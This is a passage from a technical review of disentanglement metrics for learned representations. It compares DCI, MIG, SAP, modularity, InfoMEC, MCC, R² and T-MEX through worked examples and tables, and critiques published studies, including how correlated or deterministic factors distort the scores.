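Eastwood and colleagues then compared learned encoders with constructed ones whose correct scores they knew. The "noisy factors" are the true factors plus a little noise, and the "mixed factors" are linear combinations in which each code contains nearly equal amounts of every factor. The pretrained network is an image classifier with 512 codes, and each VAE has ten. The first number in each cell comes from neural-network probes with SAGE importances, and the second comes from random forests.

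| Encoder | MPI3D: D | MPI3D: I | MPI3D: E | Cars3D: D | Cars3D: I | Cars3D: E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy factors | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Mixed factors | 0.13 / 0.17 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.72 | 0.21 / 0.08 | 1.0 / 0.99 | 1.0 / 0.78 |
| VAE | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.81 |
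| β-VAE | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.83 |
| Pretrained network | 0.16 / 0.35 | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.88 / 0.62 | 0.86 / 0.83 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.39 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.86 | 0.84 / 0.82 |

The mixed factors should have D = 0, but their measured values range from 0.08 to 0.21. These values are the baseline for the other rows. With neural-network probes, the VAE scores 0.15 on MPI3D, barely above the 0.13 of a deliberate mixture, so its score is not evidence of even partial disentanglement. The β-VAE's 0.46 is clearly higher.

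With forests as probes, raw pixels, which nobody would call disentangled, have a D of 0.84 on MPI3D, more than twice that of the β-VAE. They also beat every learned encoder on Cars3D. This is probably because there are thousands of pixels, so a forest can use different ones for different factors, and D is high when few pixels serve more than one factor. The same pixels score only 0.22 on MPI3D with neural-network probes, and 0.37 with a linear model on random wave-like functions of the codes. The raw input is therefore a necessary baseline for D, as it is for R².

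E also depends on the probe. Neural-network probes start with a linear one, which unmixes the mixed factors immediately, so E is 1. A forest has to approximate each diagonal combination with many splits, each on a single code, and E drops to 0.72 on MPI3D. The scale used for capacity matters less. Eastwood and colleagues found essentially the same ranking with a logarithmic scale as with a linear one, except for raw pixels with neural-network probes.

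They also examined whether the scores predict how useful an encoder is. They trained 30 encoders on MPI3D and gave each 14 simple tasks, seven of which were to predict a random weighted sum of the factors and seven to decide whether a factor was above its median. Across the 30 encoders, these were the correlations between each score and the average performance of low-capacity probes on the tasks:

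| Probe | D | C | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

(One table in the paper has 0.28 instead of 0.03 for C, but the p-value of 0.9 beside it fits the lower number.) E is the best predictor with both probes, but the design favours it because the tasks are simple functions of the factors used to compute E. Low-capacity probes solve these tasks, so success depends on almost exactly what E measures. The results for D are more informative. A linear probe can undo a linear mixture, so it hardly matters whether the codes are separate, but a forest of limited depth splits on one code at a time and benefits when each factor has its own.

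## Other disentanglement scores, and whether they agree

In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) use the names modularity, compactness and explicitness (ease of readout) for the properties that DCI measures with D, C and I. (Eastwood and colleagues use "explicitness" more narrowly, for their score E.) Most other scores concern only one of the three. The BetaVAE, FactorVAE and modularity scores are meant to measure whether each code captures only one factor, while MIG and SAP require each factor to be captured by only one code. InfoMEC, like DCI, has a separate score for each property.

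### Holding one factor fixed

The *BetaVAE score* and the *FactorVAE score* share their names with two variants of the VAE. For the BetaVAE score, the evaluator picks a factor at random, say size, and generates 64 pairs of discs that all have the same size but differ at random in everything else. If a code depends only on size, its two values in each pair are equal. For each code, the evaluator averages the absolute difference between these two values over the 64 pairs. The evaluator repeats this many times with different factors, then trains a linear classifier to predict from the averages which factor the pairs had in common. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new averages. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* uses 10,000 sets of averages for training and 5,000 for testing.

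The classifier can score 1 even when the codes omit a factor. Suppose an encoder copies position and size exactly but loses colour. The average difference in the first code is zero if the discs share a position, and in the second code if they share a size. If they share a colour, neither average is zero, so the classifier can identify colour by elimination.

The FactorVAE score closes this loophole by giving the classifier less information. The evaluator again fixes one factor, computes the variance of each code over 64 samples, and divides it by the code's variance over the whole data set. The classifier receives only the index of the code with the lowest ratio, and predicts the factor that most often accompanied that index in training. In the example, when the samples share a colour, both codes keep their full variance. Either code may then have the lowest ratio by chance, so the classifier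 wrongly predicts position or size, and the score falls to 2/3.

The loophole returns when the representation has spare codes. If we add eight codes of Gaussian noise to the example and make the factors Gaussian too, all ten codes are equally likely to have the lowest ratio when the discs share a colour, so in eight cases out of ten it is a noise code. A noise code never has the lowest ratio when the discs share a position or a size. The classifier therefore learns to associate noise codes with colour, and the score rises to 0.93. *A Sober Look* excludes codes with a variance below 0.05, but this removes only nearly constant codes.

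Neither score requires each code to represent only one factor. If the codes are position and size rotated by 30 degrees, fixing position leaves a quarter of the first code's variance and three-quarters of the second's. Fixing size reverses these fractions. Both classifiers can therefore identify the fixed factor every time, and both scores equal 1 for any rotation of less than 45 degrees.

### Comparing the best two codes

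The *mutual information gap* (MIG) compares the two codes that are most informative about a factor. The mutual information I(z_i; ẑ_j) is the amount by which knowing code j reduces the entropy of factor i. It is zero if they are independent, and equals the factor's entropy H(z_i) if the code determines the factor. The score is

MIG = (1/d) · Σ_i [I(z_i; ẑ_a) − I(z_i; ẑ_b)] / H(z_i),

where ẑ_a and ẑ_b are the codes with the highest and second-highest mutual information with factor i. MIG is 1 when each factor has a code that determines it and no other code carries information about it.

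To estimate mutual information, evaluators usually sort the values of each variable into bins and count how often each pair of bins occurs together. *A Sober Look* uses 20 bins and 10,000 samples. Replacing a code with an invertible function of it does not change the true mutual information, but it can change this estimate. For example, if the code is the cube of a Gaussian factor and the 20 bins have equal width, about 93% of the code's values fall in the two middle bins, and MIG drops from 1 to roughly 0.4. Carbonneau and colleagues observed the same effect with codes that follow a tangent curve. Bins with equal numbers of samples would avoid this problem.

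*Separated attribute predictability* (SAP) uses the same kind of gap but with linear prediction instead of mutual information. The evaluator predicts each factor from one code at a time, subtracts the second-highest R² from the highest, and averages over the factors. For categorical factors, a classifier's accuracy replaces R². *A Sober Look* applies a linear classifier to every factor, so its SAP values are not comparable with those from regression.

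### Modularity and InfoMEC

The *modularity* score starts from the same mutual information as MIG but compares factors for each code instead of codes for each factor. If I_ij is the mutual information between factor i and code j, and factor k has the highest value for that code, then the code's score is

1 − Σ_{i≠k} I_ij² / [(d − 1) · I_kj²].

A code scores 1 if it depends on a single factor and 0 if it is equally informative about all factors. The overall score is the unweighted average over codes.

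InfoMEC, from 2023, consists of InfoM for modularity, InfoE for explicitness and InfoC for compactness. InfoM first divides each I_ij by the factor's entropy. For each code, it then takes the largest of these values as a share of their total over the factors. If s is the average share over the codes,

InfoM = (s − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d),

so an even spread over all factors gives 0. InfoC applies the same formula to each factor's shares over the codes, with m in place of d. InfoE measures how much of the uncertainty about each factor a linear probe removes when it receives all the codes.

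### The same encoders under six scores

The following table assumes ten independent standard Gaussian factors and large samples. MIG uses 20 equal-width bins, while modularity and InfoM use exact mutual information.

| Encoder | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | MIG | SAP | Modularity | InfoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exact code per factor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two exact codes per factor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
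| Nine exact codes, tenth factor missing | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Cube of each factor | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation in pairs by 30° | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.81 |
| Rotation in pairs by 45° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

The disagreement in the second row is legitimate. Each code depends on only one factor, so modularity and InfoM should be at their maximum, and each factor has two equally good codes, so the gaps in MIG and SAP should be zero. When Carbonneau and colleagues copied each of four factors into two codes, they also got 0 for MIG and SAP and 1 for modularity. The gap scores were still 0 with four copies of each factor, because they compare only the two best codes. Copies do no harm if the aim is to know what a given code represents, but recolouring the disc would require changing both colour codes together.

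The scores can also disagree in the other direction, with high MIG and low modularity. If position and size each take whole-number values from 0 to 9, a single code equal to 10 × position + size determines both. With fine enough bins and no other informative code, MIG is 1. If the benchmark has only these two factors, the code's modularity is 0 because it depends equally on both.

Other differences in the table come from the scores' formulas. Modularity squares the mutual information and divides by the number of remaining factors, so a single competing factor barely lowers the score on a ten-factor benchmark. When every code is an even mixture of two factors, modularity is still 0.89, compared with 0.44 for InfoM and 0.70 for D.

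Carbonneau and colleagues also encoded four angles by their sines and cosines, and obtained a MIG of 0 and a SAP of 0.6. MIG is 0 because the two codes for each angle are equally informative by its measure. But only the sine has a linear trend with the angle, as with the hues earlier, so the encoder scores well on SAP for having one good code. That SAP score depends on where the angle starts. Measuring the same angles from a point 45 degrees further round would give both codes an R² of about 0.3, and SAP would be 0.

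### Agreement on trained models

In their study of more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, Locatello and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to test whether BetaVAE, FactorVAE, MIG, SAP, modularity and D rank models in the same order. All except modularity agreed strongly on dSprites and on two versions of it, one with randomly coloured shapes and one with patches of Munch's painting *The Scream* as backgrounds. Agreement was only mild on the other data sets. The pairs that agreed most closely were BetaVAE with FactorVAE, and MIG with D. One likely reason modularity differed is that it counts all codes equally, including any the model leaves unused, whereas D gives unused codes little weight.

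This general agreement was too loose for choosing a model. Locatello and colleagues used one score to select training settings, trained a model with those settings and a new random seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen model on the same data set. The model did at least as well as the random one in 80.7% of trials when judged by the score used for selection, but in 62.6% when judged by a different score.

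The longer study, *A Sober Look*, includes two models trained on 3D Shapes that look about equally disentangled when one varies their codes and inspects the resulting images. MIG is twice as high for the first model as for the second (0.66 against 0.33), but D is higher for the second (0.94 against 0.77).

To find out why scores differ, the study separated two steps shared by D, MIG, SAP and modularity. Each score first estimates a matrix of relations between factors and codes, then summarises it as one number. When the researchers applied different summaries to the same matrix, MIG, SAP and DCI's C always agreed strongly, and D agreed less with MIG and SAP. This is expected from their definitions, since MIG, SAP and C measure whether each factor is captured by one code. When each score used its own matrix, however, MIG agreed more closely with D than with SAP. SAP's linear classifiers had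 produced many small non-zero entries, which changed the ranking.

The study also found few models that encoded one factor in several separate codes. Most of the trained models either matched codes with factors one to one or mixed many codes with many factors, and in both cases the two kinds of score tend to move together. The scores therefore agree closely across these models mainly because the models rarely exhibit the cases on which the scores differ. A method that makes copies of its codes could reduce this agreement. The researchers recommend applying D's formula to both tree importances and mutual information.

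Whether scores agree also depends on the number of codes. Cao and colleagues found that scores which agree for models with about ten codes disagree for contrastive models with around 1,000. They propose *MED*, which applies D's formula to mutual information after scaling each factor's values to sum to 1.

### Constructed counterexamples

Two scores can correlate even if both are wrong. In *How Not to Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke set two minimum requirements: a score should be high for every disentangled representation and low for every entangled one. They conclude that the existing scores do not meet these requirements. In the table of six encoders, SAP violates the first because it is only 0.6 for cubes that keep every factor separate, and the FactorVAE score violates the second because it is perfect for a 30-degree rotation.

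Carbonneau and colleagues, who credit Sepliarskaia and colleagues with identifying several of these failures, tested them systematically. They built the codes directly from eight independent uniform factors, so that they knew the correct verdict. In one experiment they mixed each factor with its neighbour:

ẑ_j = (1 − α) z_j + α z_(j−1),

with the eighth factor as the neighbour of the first. At α = 0.5 each code is an even mixture of two factors, yet the BetaVAE score is still perfect. Fixing a factor lowers the differences in two codes, and each factor has its own pair, so the classifier never confuses them. MIG and SAP fall to 0, as they would if every code mixed all eight factors. D distinguishes these cases.

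The factors are not completely recoverable at the end point of this experiment, α = 0.5, although Carbonneau and colleagues describe them as completely recoverable throughout. With eight factors, alternately adding and subtracting the codes at that point always gives zero, so one combination of the factors is missing and a linear probe can explain at most 7/8 of each factor's variance. The BetaVAE score is perfect despite both this loss and the mixing.

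Carbonneau and colleagues also tested how the choice of score affects the choice of model. They trained β-VAEs with every combination of six regularisation strengths and six numbers of codes on Cars3D and on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys. They then used each score to rank the 36 models on each data set. Some pairs of scores agreed, but many had weak or negative rank correlations, including some pairs designed to measure the same property. The choice of score can therefore change which β-VAE a researcher selects. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with random forests as the best all-round score, despite its computing time and the need to tune the forests, and they recommend reporting each property and each factor separately.

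### Misassigned factors and scattered information

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) describes two ways an entangled encoder can score well. In the first, a score chooses the best code for each factor separately, as many do, so it can match one code to several factors. In the paper's example, the images show blue or yellow squares and circles. One code is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and 0 or 1 at random for the other two combinations, while a second code is pure noise. The first code predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each.

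Suppose the second code now predicts shape with 70% accuracy. Mahon and colleagues consider this an improvement, because colour and shape could now each have a code. But MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13 and SAP from 0.25 to 0.15, because the second-best code for shape has become more informative. Both scores penalise spreading a factor over two codes, so they should fall here. The drop is misleading only if one reads the scores as measures of progress towards a complete one-to-one match. To fix this, Mahon and colleagues choose the pairs jointly, using the same matching algorithm as MCC but with mutual information in place of correlation.

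Scores that examine one code at a time also miss information that only a combination of codes reveals. Suppose one code copies a binary factor exactly, and two other codes are each 0 or 1 at random but are equal when the factor is 0 and different when it is 1. MIG is 1 for this factor because neither of the other two codes is informative alone, even though together they determine the factor completely.

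Mahon and colleagues propose two replacement scores. *Single-neuron classification* (SNC) is the accuracy a of predicting a factor from its matched code alone, adjusted for the accuracy r of guessing:

SNC = max(0, (a − r)/(1 − r)).

*Neuron knockout* (NK) trains one neural network to predict the factor from all codes and another to predict it from all except the matched code. The score is how much less accurate the second network is. It is high when the matched code is indispensable and near zero when the other codes contain the same information, separately or in combination. NK therefore penalises harmless copies, as MIG does.

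On 3D Shapes, a network with access to all the codes of a β-VAE predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy. SNC was 19.9%, and removing the matched code lowered the accuracy by only 8 points. Nearly all the information about each factor was therefore also available in the other codes.

### A test on new combinations

Mahon and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict *compositional generalisation*, the ability to recognise familiar features in a new combination. They removed all images with a particular shape and size from training, then tested whether a classifier could identify both features in the removed images from their codes. The six VAE-based models they used on dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D did badly. On 3D Shapes, the β-VAE's adjusted accuracy was 99.9% on a random test set and 14.8% on new combinations. The best model, the partly supervised PartedVAE, reached 30.3%. Results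 on the other two data sets were close to zero.

The table shows the correlation between each score and accuracy on new combinations.

| Score | All data sets (18 points) | 3D Shapes only (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| SNC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| NK | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIG | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| I | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| SAP | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The evidence is thin for Mahon and colleagues' conclusion that their scores are the best predictors. Twelve of the 18 points come from data sets on which every model was near zero, so the first column partly reflects differences between data sets. On 3D Shapes alone, NK has a lower correlation than MIG, C, I and SAP, and SNC leads only because of one model, the partly supervised PartedVAE. Without that model, the correlation recomputed from the published values drops from 0.85 to about 0.43 for SNC and to about 0.66 for MIG, which puts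 MIG ahead. These numbers are from the preprint; the 2024 journal version again reports the strongest correlation for the new scores.

More recent comparisons focus on when scores fail. Joshi and colleagues (2026) stress-tested scores including MCC, R², D, MIG, InfoM and the test-based score T-MEX, and found that only the two versions of MCC were stable at small sample sizes. *Rethinking Disentanglement Under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) reports that existing measures fail when the factors depend on one another, and proposes a new measure for that case.

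### When a second score adds information

A second score is most useful if it measures a property that the first ignores. Modularity and InfoM are both 1 for the encoder that has lost a factor, so either needs a companion such as R² or InfoE, which measures how well the factors can be read from the codes. D or InfoM can cover for MIG, which does not detect when one code carries several factors. MIG or C can detect when several codes carry the same factor, which D does not penalize. Checking for such copies matters most when there are more codes than factors. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that when the numbers are equal and every factor is present, perfect modularity implies perfect compactness.

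Adding SAP to MIG, or the BetaVAE score to the FactorVAE score, usually contributes much less. The four scores measure only two properties, so agreement within each pair is weak support for a claim of recovery. Disagreement within a pair can still help with diagnosis. For example, a SAP well below MIG may indicate that the codes are nonlinear functions of the factors. Computing D from both tree importances and mutual information is a more useful way to measure the same property twice, because if the ranking changes between the two, it depends on the estimator.

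## When the true factors depend on one another

Most of the worked examples so far assumed independent factors. Many identifiability theorems allow dependence, and causal representation learning is specifically about factors that influence one another. Suppose larger discs tend to sit further to the right. A code that depends only on position then also predicts size, and most scores do not reliably distinguish it from a code that mixes position and size.

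### Codes computed by formula

To study such cases, Joshi and colleagues used untrained encoders. They sampled factors from a distribution of their choice and computed the codes with a formula, for example by rescaling each factor or mixing the factors linearly. Because the formula determines what the codes contain, any wrong result is an error of the score and not a failure of training. Most of their experiments use five or ten factors and 1,000 samples.

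They propose four properties that a good score should have:

1. The score does not change if the correlation between factors changes and the encoder stays the same.
2. The score is 1 if the encoder recovers every factor that can vary freely, even with fewer codes than factors, and below 1 if it misses one.
3. Extra codes that add no information about the factors leave the score unchanged.
4. The score is close to 0 if the codes are unrelated to the factors.

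None of the scores they tested has all four. Dependence between factors affects the first two, while the others concern surplus codes and chance.

### How correlation changes MCC

A small case shows how correlation enters the MCC. Let position z₁, size z₂ and colour z₃ have mean zero and variance one. Position and size have correlation ρ, and colour is uncorrelated with both. The encoder returns colour cleanly but adds a fraction ε of size to the position code, and the same fraction of position to the size code:

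ẑ₁ = z₁ + εz₂, ẑ₂ = εz₁ + z₂, ẑ₃ = z₃, with 0 < ε < 1.

The covariance of position with the first code is 1 + ερ. The variance of that code is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. Their correlation is therefore

r = (1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ),

and by symmetry size has the same correlation with the second code. Pairing position with the second code instead would give |ε + ρ| in the numerator, which is never larger than 1 + ερ. The matching therefore keeps the natural pairs, and

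MCC = (1 + 2r)/3.

The table gives the values for ε = 0.5. The encoder is the same in every row.

| Correlation ρ of position and size | Matched correlation r | Unmatched correlation | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

At ρ = 0.9, size is largely predictable from position, so adding half of the size to the position code mostly adds more position. Position leaves 20% of the code's variance unexplained when the factors are independent, but only 2% at ρ = 0.9. Yet changing size alone still moves the code half as much as an equal change in position alone. Someone who used this code to move the disc would resize it just as much as if the factors were independent.

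A lost factor is also hard to notice when the factors are correlated. If the encoder ignored size and returned position twice, MCC would be 0.67 with independent factors but 0.97 at ρ = 0.9, because the second copy of position would correlate strongly with size.

Printing the correlation matrix is less useful here than with independent factors. At ρ = 0.9, an encoder with one clean code per factor would have an unmatched correlation of 0.90, close to the mixed encoder's 0.95. Regressing each code on all the factors together works better. This regression reveals the mixing in the mixed encoder's position code, giving weights of 1 for position and 0.5 for size at every ρ between −1 and 1.

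In their experiments, Joshi and colleagues gave every pair of factors the same correlation and mixed the factors with random matrices. The MCC of the mixed encoders rose to as much as 0.97, and it rose more steeply with more factors. They also state that, in general, MCC approaches 1 for linearly mixed codes as ρ approaches either 1 or −1. This holds for the encoder above but not for every invertible mix. It fails for the 45-degree rotation, whose codes are proportional to the sum and the difference of position and size. Strong positive correlation makes the difference small and nearly unrelated to either factor, so the MCC falls from 0.71 at ρ = 0 to 0.60 at ρ = 0.9 and approaches 0.5 as ρ approaches 1. Correlation usually inflates the MCC of mixed codes, but a low MCC on correlated data does not rule out affine recovery.

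### D, MIG and the measure of mixing

D barely changes with correlation in the same example. For any ρ, a linear probe recovers position exactly by subtracting half of the second code from the first and rescaling. If the importances for each factor sum to 1, D is 0.61 in every row of the table.

Joshi and colleagues also found that D separates mixed from clean encoders better than MCC does when factors are correlated. But D fell almost to zero for their mixed encoders, which they count as a false negative. They are right if the encoders are being tested against a theorem that guarantees recovery up to an affine map, because the mixed codes satisfy it. If the claim is instead that each code captures one factor, the claim is false and the low D is correct.

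They call D overly sensitive because it was near zero even under what they describe as moderate mixing. But they measure mixing by the condition number, which is 1 even for a 45-degree rotation. Their matrices consist of a stretch between two random rotations, and the condition number describes only the stretch. With ten factors, the rotations alone mix everything thoroughly. For one random rotation of ten independent factors, D computed from absolute linear weights is about 0.1. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how D responds to mild mixing. A better test would vary a parameter like ε, which controls how much of the other factors enters each code.

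MIG has the more serious problem of penalising encoders that are correct by the strictest standard. In these experiments, with one clean code per factor and at least five factors, MIG fell from about 0.8 at ρ = 0 to about 0.2 at ρ = 0.99. If size predicts position, the size code is also informative about position, so the gap between the two most informative codes for position narrows even though neither code mixes the factors.

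### R² and factors that predict one another

Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors. When the representation is any invertible affine mix of the factors, a linear probe gives R² = 1 for every factor at every correlation strictly between −1 and 1, including in the example with ε = 0.5.

Yao and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their example, one factor influences another:

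z₂ = a·z₁ + e,

where e is noise independent of z₁. A code is an invertible function of z₁ alone, as the theorem in question promises. If R²₁ is the share of the variance of z₁ that the code explains, the share for z₂ is

R²₂ = R²₁ · a² Var(z₁) / (a² Var(z₁) + Var(e)).

Suppose z₁ is position, with variance one, z₂ is size, a = 2 and the noise also has variance one. A perfect code for position then has an R² of 0.8 for size. The code neither mixes the two factors nor recovers size, but a reader might conclude either from this score.

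The two papers apply R² to different questions. The advice to prefer R² applies when a probe receives all the codes and the encoder has kept all the factors, so correlation among the factors does not affect the score. The warning applies when R² is computed between a single code and a factor that the code should not contain, where correlation has a large effect.

Correlation also matters if the probe receives all the codes but the encoder has lost a factor. The remaining codes then predict part of the missing factor. With ten factors that all have pairwise correlations of 0.9, a linear probe gives these values:

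| Encoder | Mean R², independent factors | Mean R², correlations of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies nine of the ten factors | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Copies one of the ten factors | 0.10 | 0.83 |

Joshi and colleagues observed the same effect in their experiments, where R² exceeded the fraction of factors the encoder kept. Yet their summary table lists R² as satisfying their first property, which requires that correlation between factors not affect the score, whatever the encoder. R² meets this requirement only for encoders that lose no information about the factors.

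The evaluator can correct for this by regressing each factor on all the others and having the probe predict the remainder from the codes. With linear regressions and large samples, the resulting R² is still 1 for every affine mix, but it is 0 for a factor that the codes lack. It can also be low for a factor that the codes do contain, if they lack the other factors needed to compute the remainder, so it tests whether the codes contain the whole set of factors. A simpler alternative is to report, next to each uncorrected R², a baseline R² for predicting that factor from the other true factors. An R² of 0.83 is little evidence that the codes contain a factor if the baseline is 0.81.

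The same baseline applies to tests of blocks. If the true content predicts style with an R² of 0.8, the same score from a content code is not evidence of a flaw in the code.

### T-MEX

Yao and colleagues propose a score designed for dependent factors, the *test-based measurement exclusivity* score (T-MEX), which relies on *conditional independence*. A code is independent of size given position and colour if, among discs with the same position and colour, knowing the size gives no further information about the code. A code that depends only on position meets this condition, however strongly position and size are correlated.

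The calculation has four steps:

1. Write down the expected pattern, a table with a 1 where the theorem or the task says that a code should depend on a factor, and a 0 elsewhere.
2. For each code and each factor, test statistically whether the two are independent given all the other factors.
3. Build a second table with a 1 wherever the test rejects independence and a 0 elsewhere.
4. Count the entries in which the two tables differ.

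A lower T-MEX score is better, and 0 means full agreement. Joshi and colleagues, however, plot it with 1 as the best value, so readers should check the direction before comparing papers.

For the encoder with ε = 0.5, the expected pattern has a 1 for each code's own factor and zeros elsewhere. Among discs with equal position and colour, the position code rises with size, so the test should reject independence where the pattern has a 0. The same happens for the size code and position. With reliable tests, T-MEX is 2 at both ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.9, while MCC rises from 0.93 to 0.99.

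#### Errors of the tests

The tests themselves make mistakes. Let α be the probability of rejecting independence when it holds (usually set to 0.05), and β the *power*, the probability of detecting a dependence that exists. If the encoder matches the pattern, the expected score is at most

α × (number of zeros in the pattern) + (1 − β) × (number of ones).

A benchmark with ten factors and ten codes has 90 zeros. Even with perfect power, a faultless encoder can therefore have an expected score of up to 4.5. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple testing when many tests use the same sample, which reduces false alarms. A reported T-MEX of 4 cannot be interpreted without the size of the table, α and the correction used.

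T-MEX can be misleading when the test has too little statistical power or too much. At ρ = 0.99, position leaves only 2% of the variance in size unexplained, so a test on noisy codes has little independent variation to use. If the test fails to detect the mixing, the table has a 0 where the pattern also has a 0, and T-MEX improves. If the codes are exact linear functions of the factors, a test based on linear regression detects even slight mixing. T-MEX would then be 2 for both ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, although the encoder with ε = 0.01 is excellent for nearly every purpose.

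Yao and colleagues cite a known result that when the conditioning variables are continuous, no conditional independence test that controls false alarms has power against every kind of dependence. They use the *projected covariance measure*, which tests whether one variable improves the prediction of another once the remaining ones are known. The test is valid only if its regressions are accurate. Linear regressions were adequate in their simulation, where the factors are linearly related. On a benchmark with strongly nonlinear relations, linear regressions could fail to remove all of the other factors' influence and cause false alarms.

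T-MEX also doesn't show whether the factor can be recovered from the code. A code that contains the square of position depends only on position, so it fits the pattern, but it doesn't distinguish left from right. R² from a flexible probe would reveal the loss. The pattern must also match the claim. With ten factors and a pattern of one factor per code, codes of pure noise score better than a complete affine mix of the factors, even though they contain no information about the factors. The noise gets 14 errors on average at α = 0.05 (9.5 missing dependences and 4.5 false alarms), while the mix gets 90.

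#### Experiments with T-MEX

Yao and colleagues simulated five variables, each a sum of some of the others plus Gaussian noise. Two were observed directly. The other three, z₁, z₂ and z₃, were observed only through two nonlinear views, and only z₁ was common to both. The encoder had to isolate z₁, which the researchers needed to estimate the effect of one observed variable on the other. They compared three encoders on 50 data sets of 4,096 samples each. Encoder A trained for 50,001 steps and encoder B for 51. Encoder C was encoder A with a deliberate fault, 0.2z₂ − 0.1z₃ added to its code.

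| Encoder | T-MEX | R² for z₁ | R² for z₂ | R² for z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
| B: barely trained | 1.18 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| C: A with z₂ and z₃ mixed in | 2.00 | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 |

The pattern has one 1 and two zeros, so a perfect encoder would have an expected T-MEX of at most 0.10 if the tests are powerful. Encoder A's score is close to this. The simulation's equations imply that z₁ alone explains exactly 75% of the variance in z₂ and 80% of the variance in z₃. These figures match encoder A's R² values in the table, so its high R² for z₂ and z₃ is not evidence of mixing.

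C's code contains z₂ directly, yet it predicts z₂ less well than A's code does. The published values are consistent with A's code falling as z₁ rises. Adding z₂, which rises with z₁, would then cancel part of the information about z₂ that the code already carried. A low R² for an unwanted factor therefore does not prove that the code excludes it.

Yao and colleagues report that T-MEX also tracked the error in the estimated effect across the three encoders. But three encoders are few, and the score doesn't measure how large a fault is. For example, C has a T-MEX of 2 even though z₁ still explains 94% of the variance in its code.

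Their other experiment used 44 real video recordings, each of three ants, from a randomised trial of whether a treatment changes grooming. The researchers trained 2,400 classifiers on features from a pretrained image network to label each frame as grooming or not. A useful label should depend on the ants' behaviour and, given that behaviour, be independent of the treatment. Any remaining dependence on the treatment would bias the estimated effect even if most labels were right. T-MEX tested only for this dependence, so its score was either 0 or 1.

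Among classifiers with an accuracy above 80%, those with a T-MEX of 0 had smaller errors on average in the estimated treatment effect (p = 0.0047). This supports using the score as a warning sign, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value alone would indicate. All the classifiers learned from the same few recordings, so they are not independent observations, and there are so many of them that even a small difference can be statistically significant. The experiment does show that T-MEX can be computed from samples with recorded true variables, without an artificial generator.

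#### Causal links are no substitute

Papers on causal representation learning often report how many causal links between the codes are wrong. Yao and colleagues tested whether a correct set of links implies correct codes. They generated 100 systems of three causally related factors and used an encoder whose first code mixed two of the factors. A standard algorithm for finding causal links recovered the correct ones in 77 systems. This shows that correct links can coexist with mixed codes, though the rate may differ elsewhere because the noise in these systems was very small compared with the causal effects.

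### Factors that determine one another

Correlated factors can still vary separately, unless one is an exact function of the others, as in the resistor and spring examples earlier. Joshi and colleagues define the *effective dimension* as d_eff = d − k, where k is the number of independent equations that the factors satisfy. A resistor's four factors (temperature, resistance, current and voltage) satisfy two such equations, so the effective dimension is 2.

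Their second property requires a score of 1 for an encoder that keeps temperature and current but drops resistance and voltage, because both can be computed from the factors it keeps. They tested this with ten factors and encoders that copied some of them exactly. In one version, the second factor was the cube of the first, z₂ = z₁³. In another, one factor depended on two others, as voltage does in V = IR.

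When the encoder dropped the cube, R² and D correctly stayed near 1. When it dropped the factor that depended on two others, both scores fell as if the encoder had lost something independent. MCC was 1 in every case, even for encoders that had lost important factors, because the version of MCC they used averages only over matched pairs. They conclude that no existing score can detect redundancy that involves several factors.

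That conclusion is too strong for R². If the codes contain current and resistance, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough samples can learn to multiply them, and R² for voltage approaches 1. The reported results look more like those of a linear probe. A linear probe explains 60% of the variance in the cube of a Gaussian factor, so the mean R² over ten factors is 0.96 if the other nine are recovered perfectly. It explains none of the variance in the product of two independent factors with mean zero, so the mean falls to 0.90, the same as when an independent factor is lost. The paper describes its probe inconsistently, as noted earlier, so this explanation can't be confirmed from its text. An evaluator who suspects a deterministic link should use a flexible probe and check that it can compute the dependent factor from the true values of the others.

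#### A perfect encoder can lose points

Deterministic links also affect the scores of encoders that copy every factor. If z₂ = z₁³, either code determines both factors. A nonlinear probe can use either code, and D falls below 1 if the probe divides importance between them. With an even split, D would be 0.83 for five factors and 0.98 for 20. Joshi and colleagues observed a dip that shrank with more factors but did not disappear with more samples.

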